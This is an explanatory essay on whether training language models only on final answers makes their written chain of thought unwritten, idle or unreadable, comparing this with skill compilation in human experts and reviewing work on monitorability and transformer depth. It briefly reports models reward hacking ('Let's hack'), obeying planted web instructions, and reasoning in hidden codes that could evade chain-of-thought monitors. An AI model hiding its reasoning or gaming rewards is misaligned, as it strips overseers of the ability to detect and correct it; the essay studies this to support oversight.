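# Does training on outcomes alone compile away readable reasoning, as practice does in human experts?

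## What outcome-only training rewards and what could be lost

Many current large language models write out long stretches of working before they answer a hard question. To catch misbehavior, their developers rely partly on reading this working, mostly with the help of other models. Yet much of the training that makes these models good at hard questions rewards only the final answer. People who practice a skill tend to stop spelling out their steps, and experts often describe their own methods badly. The psychologist John Anderson used the term *knowledge compilation* for the process in which practice turns stated, step-by-step knowledge into direct habits of action. Some AI safety researchers worry that training on results alone could do something similar to the working that models write.

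### 47 × 36 with and without steps

A language model processes text in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. To produce each token, the model runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers once, in what is called a *forward pass*. The top layer outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

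A model that answers 47 × 36 immediately has to compute 1692 in the few forward passes that produce the answer. Long multiplication gives an idea of how much work that is. The units are 7 × 6 = 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. The tens are 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 4 = 49, so we write 9 and carry 4 again. The hundreds are 4 × 3 + 4 = 16. A network may use a different method, but either way the intermediate numbers don't appear in the output.

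A model that is allowed to write before it answers can put down 47 × 6 = 282, then 47 × 30 = 1410, then 282 + 1410 = 1692. The text between the question and the final answer is the *chain of thought* (CoT). The model reads this text back, so once it has written 282, every later pass takes that number in at the bottom layer, as input. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) calls the silent route up through the layers "vertical" and the written route along the text "horizontal". In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, only the written route lets a result from a late layer get back to an early one, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can hold therefore has to pass through the text.

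Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer network to multiply two four-digit numbers. Trained only on questions and answers, it got fewer than 1% right, and a twelve-layer version did no better. The same two-layer design reached 100% when training began with the full written working and removed a little more of it each round, until only the question and answer remained. The design was therefore capable of multiplying without written steps, but training on answers alone did not teach it to.

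A *CoT monitor* is an automated system, often another language model, that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The answer 1692 is the same whether a model multiplied 47 by 36 or copied the result from a file it should not have opened, so the monitor needs to see the steps to have a chance of telling which happened.

### Two ways of training on the answer

In outcome-only training, the signal depends only on the final answer. This training has two forms, which treat the chain of thought very differently.

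In *answer-only fine-tuning*, the developer gives the model questions paired with answers and adjusts its weights to minimize

loss = −log p(answer | question)

If the model gives 1692 a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 90% it is about 0.1. The formula doesn't include the steps, and the model learns not to write any. Training on worked examples would instead minimize −log p(steps | question) − log p(answer | question, steps), so giving 282 or 1410 a low probability would also increase the loss.

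*Outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning* (RLVR, from "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards") lets the model write what it likes. The model produces a chain of thought and an answer, a checker compares the answer with the correct one, and the reward is, say, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then moves the weights in the direction

(reward − baseline) × ∇ log p(chain, answer | question)

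Here ∇ log p is the change in the weights that most raises the log-probability of what the model just wrote, and the baseline is roughly the model's usual reward on that question. Training makes the whole response more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 responses per question, used their average reward as the baseline, and divided each response's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right response gets a factor of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question.

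The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the same factor multiplies every token's term. According to Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, mainstream methods never push a token's probability down in a response that ends correctly, or up in one that ends wrongly. The reward depends only on the final answer. Three responses to 47 × 36 would earn the same reward if one worked through 282 and 1410 to reach 1692, one wrongly wrote 47 × 6 = 292 but still answered 1692, and one discussed the weather before answering 1692.

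Over many samples, however, the pushes do not come out equal. The expected reward on a question is the sum, over all the chains the model might write, of

p(chain | question) × p(correct answer | question, chain)

Training on outcomes makes a chain more common, on average, if it is followed by correct answers more often than the model's other chains are. If working out partial products helps, training will make partial products more common. In this sense, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a search for the chains that are most useful in reaching a high-reward answer. But training can also make the model better at reaching the right answer from a poor chain. Once the model would answer 1692 whatever it had written, all chains earn the same reward, so the reward no longer favors keeping or dropping the working. Any change in the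 text then depends on chance drift and on whatever else is in the training.

The usual alternative is to reward the steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes an outcome-level reward as zero at every token except the last, and a step-level reward as adding a score at the end of each step. A competent step-level grader would mark 292 as wrong even though the final answer is correct, and would give no reward for the weather remarks. The risk is that the model learns to write steps that score well but may not reflect how it gets its answers.

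Models are rarely trained on outcomes alone. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company's best-known example of learning from correctness alone, had a second reward of equal weight for putting its reasoning between designated tags. Its reasoning was still hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, as well as preference models, which score responses for qualities people want. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the harmlessness model scored the reasoning as well.

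Length penalties are another common addition. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a standard version that gives a correct response a reward of 1 − γ × length, where γ is a small constant, and a wrong response 0. With γ at 0.001, a correct response of 20 tokens gets 0.98 and one of 200 tokens gets 0.80. Unlike a reward for correctness alone, this favors dropping written working that the model doesn't need to reach the right answer.

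Developers sometimes depart from outcome-only training accidentally. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that automated graders at OpenAI had access to chains of thought during part of the training of several released models. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its own models. So when a commercial model's chains of thought change, the reward for correct answers is only one possible cause.

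### What "erosion" can mean

People who say that training erodes written reasoning may mean any of three losses, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The steps may go *unwritten*. The model answers 1692 straight away, and any partial products it computes stay inside the forward pass. Researchers study this loss by measuring *no-CoT capability*, which is what a model can solve when it must answer without writing any reasoning. A high score shows that the model could leave out its steps, but not that it does so when free to write them.

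The steps may also become *idle*. The model still correctly writes 282 + 1410 = 1692, but its answer no longer depends on that step. Reading the chain will not reveal this, so an experimenter has to alter it, for instance by cutting it short or changing 282 to 382, and see whether the answer changes. The size of the change is the chain's *causal importance*. This test can mislead, because a model that notices the planted error and corrects it will also answer 1692, even though it is using its steps.

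Or the steps may become *unreadable* while the model goes on using them. Suppose the model learns to record partial products in a private shorthand that looks like noise, or like ordinary prose about something else. Deleting the shorthand would make the answers go wrong, so its causal importance is high, but the reasoning has lost *legibility*, which is how well a reader can follow it.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, draw nearly the same lines. Their "post-hoc rationalization" is the idle case and their "encoded reasoning" is the unreadable one. By "internalized reasoning" they mean that the model computes silently while it writes filler, which belongs with the unwritten steps, since there is text on the page but the steps are not in it. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to show each fault on purpose,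 and then measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed under three interventions:

- They removed the chain. An answer that stays just as probable did not need it.
- They reworded the chain without changing its meaning. If the answer suffers, the model was relying on something other than the plain sense of the words.
- They swapped in a chain of the same length from an unrelated task. If the answer survives this but not removal, the model needed the extra passes and not the content.

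Their explanation of the idle case follows from the formulas above. Training rewards an accurate answer whether or not it depends on the chain.

*Faithfulness* is the broader question of how well the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Idle steps are unfaithful almost by definition. But a chain can be legible and causally important and still leave out something that mattered, such as a hint in the question that tipped the model toward one answer. Human experts seem to show more than one of these losses at once. A chess master who sees a move without talking it through has left the steps unwritten, and the steps in an explanation put together afterwards may also be idle.

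### Why overseers read the chain

Overseers ultimately want *monitorability*, which OpenAI defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a system's behavior, such as whether it cheated on a test. All three losses threaten it. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues made the best-known case for protecting it. The group included some forty authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organizations.

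The paper argues that chains of thought are useful to monitors now but may not remain so. When models exploit a flaw in their reward or obey instructions planted in a web page, they often write this explicitly in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The paper gives two reasons to expect this. On hard enough tasks, the model has to use the text as working memory, so at least some of its reasoning must appear there. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning merely out of habit. The paper puts more weight on necessity, because training can change a habit, and a large model may well be able to compute 47 × 36 without writing anything. Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, the incriminating part could still be missing.

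Scaled-up outcome-based training comes first on their list of threats. Earlier training relied mostly on text that people had written or judged, which kept the model's language close to human language. Training that checks only answers does nothing to keep it close, so with enough of this training the chain of thought might drift away from readable English. Their list also includes direct grading of the chain, indirect effects on the chain from grading final outputs, and new architectures that reason in internal states without writing.

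Outcome-only training can both protect readable reasoning and put it at risk, a tension the paper acknowledges. Grading the chain of thought is among the listed risks because a model that loses reward for what it writes may learn to write something more presentable. Outcome-only training avoids this, since the model can write down a plan to cheat without losing reward for writing it. That is a good part of why monitors catch anything at all, but because the checker ignores the chain, the chain may also drift away from readable language.

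The warning was partly a forecast, and the evidence since is mixed. In December 2025, OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, but noted that these were only two data points. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that by September 2026 safety researchers were saying OpenAI's newest model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Two months later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and his colleagues there predicted in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

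With practice, human experts seem to become less able to explain their steps. Does rewarding only the final answer similarly lead models to stop writing their steps, stop depending on them, or write them in a form that nobody else can follow?

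## The case that rewarding answers compiles reasoning away

A learner driver thinks "clutch, gear, clutch" at every junction. A year later, she can change gear while holding a conversation. The argument that outcome-only training will have a similar effect on language models depends on how practice changed her driving, which psychologists disagree about.

Paul Fitts and Michael Posner gave the standard description of the change in their book *Human Performance* (1967). In the *cognitive* stage, the learner works out what to do and often talks herself through the instructions. In the *associative* stage, she makes fewer mistakes and the steps begin to run together. By the *autonomous* stage, she performs quickly and has attention to spare. These stages describe the course of learning but don't explain it, and in 1982 John Anderson proposed a mechanism.

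### How practice removes steps in Anderson's theory

Anderson distinguished *declarative* knowledge, the facts a person can state, from *procedural* knowledge, which consists of rules of the form IF condition THEN action. "7 × 6 = 42" and the instruction "multiply the right-hand digits first" are both declarative, and a person can recall and examine them. A rule fires when its condition matches what the person has in mind, without the person recalling or examining it.

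A beginner at long multiplication has memorized the instructions but has no rules for carrying them out. Her facts for the first column might be:

- First multiply the two right-hand digits.
- Then write the last digit of the product and carry the other.

To use them she relies on rules so general that they would work for any task:

- IF there is a task but no instruction in mind, THEN recall the next instruction.
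- IF there is an instruction in mind, THEN carry it out.

To multiply 47 × 36, a beginner recalls the first instruction and carries it out by recalling that 7 × 6 = 42. Then she recalls the second instruction, writes 2 and carries 4. This is slow, and she has to keep each instruction in mind while she acts on it, which is why beginners repeat them to themselves.

Knowledge compilation changes this in two ways. *Proceduralization* builds the recalled facts into the rules. After some practice, she has rules made for multiplication:

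- IF the goal is to multiply two numbers, THEN recall the product of their right-hand digits.
- IF that product has come to mind, THEN write its last digit and carry the other.

Neither rule needs an instruction in mind, so the verbal rehearsal drops out. *Composition* then merges rules that fire one after the other. If the fact that 7 × 6 = 42 goes into the merged rule as well, she ends up with:

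- IF the goal is to multiply two numbers whose right-hand digits are 7 and 6, THEN write 2 and carry 4.

She still gets 1692, but the number 42 no longer comes to mind on the way.

Anderson and others later turned the theory into ACT-R, a computer model of the mind that combines the two processes. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains how. When two rules fire in sequence, ACT-R creates a new rule that does what both did, without recalling any fact that the first rule recalled for the second to use. The new rule starts with a low *utility*, a running estimate of how useful a rule is, so ACT-R keeps using the old pair at first. Each time the pair fires, ACT-R creates the same new rule again and raises its utility. After enough repetitions, ACT-R uses the new rule instead of the pair.

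ACT-R also adjusts a rule's utility U whenever a reward follows its use:

U ← U + α(R − U)

Here α sets the speed of learning, and R is the reward minus the time between the rule's firing and the reward. A compiled rule reaches the same answer sooner, so its R is higher. ACT-R thus has a built-in penalty for slow methods, while outcome-only training has none, because a right answer earns the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 20. Applying Anderson's theory to language models therefore requires another reason why training would favor skipping steps.

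*Understanding ACT-R* (2013) gives an extreme example of compilation. A person who repeatedly adds 36 and 23 could replace six general rules for addition with a single one: "If the goal is to add 36 and 23, then write 59." It also criticizes ACT-R for not specifying when such a rule would form. The utility mechanism partly addresses this, since when the new rule takes over depends on the number of repetitions.

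Some of the evidence for compiled rules comes from testing whether people can use their knowledge in both directions, because a fact can be used in either direction but an IF–THEN rule runs only one way. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, had people memorize eight examples, each of which followed a different rule, and then apply the rules to new cases over four or five days. At first, participants could use the rules equally well in both directions, but over the days they became better at using them in the direction they had practiced. This fits the idea that practice had turned the facts into one-way rules.

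### Logan's race between calculating and remembering

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that practice leaves the method unchanged but lets the learner remember answers instead of working them out. Children first add 4 and 3 by counting. After meeting the problem many times, they remember that the answer is 7. They haven't become faster counters, and as adults they can still count if they need to.

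In Logan's theory, every time a person attends to a problem, memory stores a separate record of it, which he called an *instance*. When the problem comes up again, all its instances race against one another and against the calculation, and the first to finish supplies the answer. Practice leaves the calculation's speed unchanged but makes memory faster, because the more instances there are, the more likely it is that one of them is retrieved unusually quickly. If retrieval times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second, the fastest of two instances takes half a second on average, and the fastest of ten takes a tenth of a second.

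Logan proved that a broad class of distributions leads to the same general pattern, a *power law*:

RT = a + bN^(−c)

RT is the response time after N practice trials. The constant a is a floor that practice can't lower, b is the time that practice can save, and c is the rate of learning. In the exponential example, a is 0, b is one second and c is 1. Psychologists had already found such curves in skills from cigar rolling to proving theorems in geometry. Anderson's theory predicts them too, so psychologists couldn't use the curve alone to decide between the theories. Logan's theory also predicts that the spread of a person's response times shrinks with the same exponent c as the average.

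He tested this on *alphabet arithmetic*, a task for which adults have no ready answers. Participants judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. At first they counted through the alphabet, taking about 400 to 500 milliseconds for each extra letter. They trained on 80 problems, which paired ten letters with the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and included a true and a false version of each equation. They saw each problem 72 times over 12 sessions.

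For true equations with 2 to add, Logan's best-fitting curve had a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 and c = 0.317. This gives about 2.4 seconds on the first trial, 1.4 on the tenth and 0.9 on the 72nd, so the first nine repetitions saved about twice as much time as the next 62. By the twelfth session, adding 5 took hardly longer than adding 2, which suggests that people had stopped counting. In a thirteenth session, participants worked with the half of the alphabet they had not practiced. They slowed down sharply, and each count again took about 400 milliseconds, because they had learned the answers to 80 problems rather than a faster way to count.

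The fit was not perfect. For problems with 5 to add, learning suddenly sped up after about 24 presentations. Several participants said they had deliberately memorized these problems because they were the hardest. Logan, who tried the task himself, remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders.

Rickard (1997) ran similar experiments with made-up arithmetic and found that people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. Their learning was again highly specific to the practiced problems. The power law held separately for the trials people solved by calculation and for those they solved from memory, but not for all trials combined, which is evidence against Logan's version of the race. The results still support the shift from method to memory, which is the part that matters for language models.

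Logan argued that his participants had not compiled their counting in Anderson's sense. If practice had merged neighboring steps, they should have moved from counting by ones to counting by twos and then by fours. They went directly from counting by ones to remembering the answers. Logan thought people probably learn in more than one way, and he didn't conclude that Anderson was wrong about other skills. In Logan's own first experiment, which asked people to tell words from non-words, participants became slightly faster even on items they had never seen.

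The two theories make different predictions about new problems. A compiled rule works for every problem that meets its condition, so the rule for 7 and 6 speeds up 87 × 56 as well as 47 × 36, and the more general rules speed up any multiplication. A remembered instance helps only with its own problem. Someone who has compiled general rules therefore stays fast when the numbers change, while someone who relies on instances has to go back to calculating.

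This difference would matter to anyone monitoring a language model. If training compiles general rules into the model's weights, the model could stop writing out its steps even on unfamiliar problems. If training stores instances, the model could skip the steps only on problems much like those it trained on, and would still write out its reasoning on others. Either way, practiced work leaves little to observe. Logan pointed out that people can watch themselves work through a calculation, but retrieval is a single step, which may help explain why experts often describe their own methods inaccurately.

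### When it pays a model to skip a step

In the comparison with models, the chain of thought corresponds to the beginner's muttered instructions and intermediate results, and the weights correspond to compiled rules and stored instances. In ACT-R, practice can compile away the recall of a fact but not an interaction with the outside world, such as looking at a thermometer, because the reading isn't in memory. Writing a chain of thought and reading it back isn't such an interaction unless the model uses a tool such as a search engine, because the text otherwise comes only from the question, the weights and the random choice of tokens. In principle, then, a model with enough layers could compute silently whatever it would have written.

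Korbak and colleagues note that reinforcement learning treats the chain of thought much as it treats the network's internal activity, so it doesn't favor a reasoning step for being written out. Whether a written step survives training depends on how it affects accuracy.

Suppose a model solves a kind of problem in ten written steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and the model never notices them, it reaches the right answer with probability

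0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

Suppose the model can also answer directly. If its direct answers are right 95% of the time, they earn more reward on average than written reasoning does, so training makes them more common. At 80%, they earn less, and training makes the written steps more common instead. Direct answers can be less accurate and still earn more when the chain is longer. At 95% accuracy they earn more than any chain of six or more such steps, but at 80% the chain must have at least 23.

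Each written step risks an error, and this risk takes the place of ACT-R's penalty on time. A model may therefore get more reward by leaving steps out, even though training does not penalize length.

The advantage in this example is small, but training can pick it up. In a group of 16 responses to one question, half with written steps and half without, the half without steps contains on average about 0.4 more right answers. That difference varies randomly by about one answer, so a single question shows very little. Over 100 questions, the average advantage would be about three and a half times its standard error.

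The model also has to try the direct route now and then. If it writes out its steps in a fraction q of its responses and answers directly in the rest, with accuracy r, its expected reward is

0.904q + r(1 − q)

The standard way to give a network control over q is through its log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)). The pull of the reward on the log-odds is then

q(1 − q)(0.904 − r)

When r is 0.95, this is negative, so written steps become rarer. But the factor q(1 − q) is about 25 times smaller when the model writes its steps 99% of the time than when it does so half the time. If the model always writes them, the factor is zero, and training never shifts it toward the direct route, even though that route would be better.

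But the model could go from ten steps to none gradually. Suppose it merges two neighboring steps into one and gets the merged step right 98.5% of the time. Two separate steps would both be right only 98% of the time, so the merger raises overall accuracy from 90.4% to 90.9%. With more practice, another pair may become worth merging. This gradual merging is very close to Anderson's composition. It also avoids the exploration problem, because a model that has always written ten steps is much more likely to skip one by chance than to skip them all.

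For any of this to happen, the model must become accurate enough at answering without written steps. The way training credits a successful response may help. It raises the probability of the final answer given both the question and the chain. Because the network can draw on the question directly as well as on the written steps when it produces that answer, the update may strengthen a direct link between question and answer. Similarly, Logan's participants stored an answer in memory each time they counted it out. A model can therefore practice answering directly even while it writes everything out. With sixteen responses per question, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, four passes through the same questions would give the model 64 attempts at each. That is about as many exposures as Rickard's participants needed, although adjusting a network's weights differs greatly from forming a human memory.

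A model's weights can hold shortcuts for computing an answer, as well as memorized answers. Suppose a model has to add 25 numbers and give only the last digit of the total. Adding them step by step takes 24 additions, one after another. But a network can also add the numbers in pairs, then add the pair totals in pairs, and so on, finishing in five rounds because it does the additions in each round at the same time. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, draw on an earlier proof that such shortcuts exist for every process in which a system moves between a fixed set of states according to its inputs. The number of layers the shortcuts need grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. So a model that writes a long chain of thought does not necessarily need it.

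*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives some idea of how much harder it can be for a network to learn a task without intermediate thinking steps. In its experiment, a small network moved around a grid and earned a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. Pretraining had taught the network simpler skills, each triggered by a special symbol. One version could produce these symbols as a primitive kind of thinking, and it learned the full task quickly. A version with the same pretraining but no symbols also began to learn the task, but needed many more rounds of training. Neither version learned without pretraining. Reward alone can thus teach a network to think when thinking gives it access to skills it already has, but with enough training it can also teach the network to do the task without thinking steps.

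From all this follows a condition for compilation. Outcome-only training tends to remove a written step from a given kind of question if

p(correct | step left out) > p(correct | step written)

provided that the model sometimes leaves the step out and has enough layers to do without it. If the two probabilities are equal, even a slight penalty on length will tip the balance toward silence.

The best version of the "yes" view is therefore that, as a model practices, one kind of question after another will meet the condition, starting with the easiest and most familiar. The model would still write out its reasoning on questions that are hard for it.

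The argument is sensitive to the 99% figure. If the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it gets all ten right about 99% of the time, and a direct answer is better only if it is right more often than that. A model that catches and repairs its own mistakes will also do better than the simple formula predicts. Training that improves direct answers will probably improve written reasoning too, so direct answers may never become the more accurate of the two.

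### Who draws the comparison with experts

Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, make the comparison most directly. They treat written reasoning as the model's working memory and describe training in terms of the "four stages of competence", a popular scheme that runs from not knowing that one is bad at something to being good at it without conscious effort. They trained several models on programming questions, school mathematics and common-sense puzzles, rewarding correct final answers. They report that the reasoning grew longer as the models improved, peaked, and then shortened while accuracy stayed level. The trained models also kept their performance when they had to answer without reasoning. They conclude that reasoning "scaffolded learning but is no longer needed".

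This is what the theory of compilation predicts, but the evidence is thin. Singh and colleagues describe 100 rounds of training with measurements every 50, which leaves very few points for tracing a rise, a peak and a fall. Many of the questions were multiple choice, and GSM8K, the mathematics set, consists of grade-school problems that good models can often solve without writing much. The researchers themselves caution that a short chain of thought doesn't show that a model has internalized anything the way a person does. They also found that performance on other kinds of task began to drop once the reasoning started to shrink. This could mean the models had learned something as specific as Logan's instances, or simply that training on one task made them forget others.

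The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* comes closest to Logan's theory. Its author doesn't cite Logan, but proposes that explicit and implicit reasoning "race each other" during training to earn the reward. If the implicit route wins, the written reasoning may remain as *vestigial* text, like an organ that has lost its function but hasn't disappeared.

The post includes a test of this idea on a model that researchers had trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward depended on a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians, and the trained model followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When Andy Arditi, one of those researchers, made the same model answer without any reasoning, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time with its usual instructions and 81.3% with instructions that didn't ask for reasoning. The post's author takes this to mean that the model could mostly apply the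 rule without writing out its reasoning, and attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar format. But the written reasoning may well account for some of the gap, which is 18 points even in the better case, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

If the author is right, compilation could be hard to notice. The model would be like a child who already knows that 4 + 3 = 7 but still counts on her fingers. Her counting would look the same as before, although she no longer needed it. In terms of the three losses, the steps would become idle before they went unwritten, and might never go unwritten. The author adds that a length penalty would probably remove the useless text, but worries that it would also encourage models to pack hidden information into fewer words.

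Tsilivis and colleagues compare models with learner drivers, who first master each pedal and maneuver and later drive without thinking about them. They call the corresponding process in a network *internalization*. Their formal definition requires the new weights to give the same output as the slow procedure on every possible input, and to do so faster. When they trained networks to drop their written steps, the results met this definition only in part. The networks matched the slow procedure on the kinds of input they had practiced, but their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds fell as the number of steps shrank. The researchers see the same weakness in people, who make more mistakes on autopilot when conditions change.

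Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (2026), a discussion of safety for a wider public, also draws comparisons with experts. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen looks at the board and knows, without narrating his reasons for considering a knight move, and dancers don't think through which muscles to contract. Andresen uses these examples to introduce models designed to reason without text. He makes a separate argument about models that do write: because generating tokens takes money and time, developers have reason to favor models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This pressure would speed up compilation, but it comes from the cost of running a model, not from the reward for correct answers.

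### A precedent in game-playing programs

Engineers have sometimes compiled slow deliberation into fast judgment on purpose. Tsilivis and colleagues give the examples of the checkers program Arthur Samuel described in 1959 and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go in 2017.

Samuel's program chose its moves by looking several moves ahead, and it learned from this search in two ways. It stored positions with the scores that the search had found for them, much like Logan's instances. It also adjusted a general formula for judging positions so that the formula's score without looking ahead better matched the score from the search. This second way is closer to Anderson's compiled rules, because the improved formula also applied to positions that had never come up before.

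AlphaGo Zero used a neural network that looked at the board and produced a probability p for every possible move, along with an estimate v of who would win. Before each move in training, a search program used the network to explore the game ahead 1,600 times. The search arrived at better move probabilities, π. Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training then minimized

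loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first part teaches the network to predict the winner. The second moves its immediate judgment of each move toward the conclusion that the search needed 1,600 explorations to reach. A better network then makes the next search better, which gives the network a better target to learn from.

Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's compiled network reached a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. An earlier version of AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion, was rated 3,144. Compilation had put much of the search's skill into a single forward pass. But adding AlphaGo Zero's own search to the trained network still raised the rating by more than 2,000 points, to 5,185.

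The precedent shows that a network can absorb the results of slow reasoning in a domain as complex as Go. But AlphaGo Zero's loss trained the network directly to imitate the slow process. Researchers have done something similar with written reasoning by training models to drop their steps a few at a time. A reward for correct answers doesn't train a model to imitate anything, so it can compile reasoning away only if the model's direct answers improve as a side effect and then become more accurate than the answers it reaches through written reasoning.

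## The case that written reasoning survives, or that experts are a poor comparison

The best-developed objection to the case for compilation is that a model's direct answers may never match its written reasoning on problems that require more successive steps than one forward pass can perform. Another is that rewarding correct answers reinforces whatever writing leads to them, so it should improve the chain of thought rather than erode it. Some critics also reject the comparison with experts, because an expert can perform without describing her skill, while a model works from the text it has written.

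### Some calculations are too long for one forward pass

Given five cups in a row and a list of instructions that each rearrange them, a person can work out the final order by writing down the new order after each instruction. A model that has to answer immediately must combine the whole list within its layers.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of this puzzle with 60 possible orders. Four-layer networks that wrote down the running order solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When they replaced this writing with unrelated text, the networks were right 1.5% to 1.9% of the time, about as often as guessing would be (1.7%).

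Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what transformers could compute with different amounts of writing if they had the best possible weights:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what a circuit of fixed depth can compute. This excludes some puzzles like the cups, and deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links. |
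| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not the route problem |
| About n | Every process that moves between a fixed set of states according to its inputs, including the cups |
| A power of n, such as n² | With high enough powers, exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the first two rows depend on unproven conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. The abilities in the last two rows assume a slight change to the standard transformer.

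These results concern what an ideal transformer could do. He and colleagues proved a limit on any transformer that has already been trained, by whatever method. If an experimenter replaces its chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model can do no better than the best circuit of fixed depth. They call that circuit's accuracy the *ceiling* of the task. For long lists of cup instructions, the ceiling is barely above guessing, so no training could teach a model with a fixed number of layers to follow them without writing out its reasoning. Consistent with this, networks in the experiments that were trained by reinforcement learning to produce only a correct final answer solved 71% to 80% of 32-instruction lists with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

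The tests on larger models are harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B, an open model, solved 62% of four-instruction puzzles when it could write out its reasoning and at most 3% when it couldn't. Lack of depth can't explain that gap, because a deep network should be able to combine four rearrangements without writing, and the model did just as badly on simpler puzzles that have known shortcuts. On competition mathematics, removing the written reasoning lowered several open models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points, but nobody knows how well a model could possibly do on those problems without it.

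Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest calculation that a system can do between one readable piece of text and the next. To measure it, they break the network into simple operations, each on one or two numbers, and count operations that can run in parallel as a single step. Adding eight numbers therefore has a depth of three, because it takes four sums in parallel, then two, then one.

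By this measure, Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 4,490, and the 27-billion-parameter version at most 11,662. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its depth limit is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of its input would raise that limit by only 20.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a close variant of this measure mostly follows the number of layers in open models and has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Designs that loop internal states back through the network could raise the figure sharply, but in ordinary transformers, the number of successive steps a model can take without writing them down has grown far more slowly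 than ability.

This matters to overseers because a plan is harder to hide when a model has to work it out in writing. If the model doesn't need its chain of thought, it can leave the plan out or disguise it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) draws this conclusion, and calls the first case chain of thought as *computation* and the second chain of thought as *rationalization*.

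People who expect compilation can accept these theorems and still argue that a fixed number of layers can handle long problems. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers are enough for puzzles like the cups with up to 107 instructions. With 80 layers, as in one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the limit is about 440,000 instructions. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In He and colleagues' experiments, two-layer networks learned to follow about 8 instructions silently, four-layer networks about 30 and eight-layer networks about 110. But during training, the researchers gave the networks the correct running order after every instruction, which outcome-only training wouldn't do.

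Some problems probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a standard form of planning, in which an agent chooses a series of actions. Still, much of what overseers want to catch may not require long calculations. A model might need only a step or two of reasoning to think of cheating on a programming task by editing the tests. Depth also doesn't determine how much a model writes. Safety researchers say that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, yet its depth is at most about twice GPT-4's.

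He and colleagues also point out that their theorems don't require a chain to be faithful or readable by humans. A model could record the order of the cups in a private code and still satisfy every theorem. Estimates of opaque serial depth depend heavily on whether the text is assumed to be readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a model that revises whole passages over many rounds. The model's estimated depth is 1.1 times that of the comparable ordinary Gemma model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and 28.6 times if they can't.

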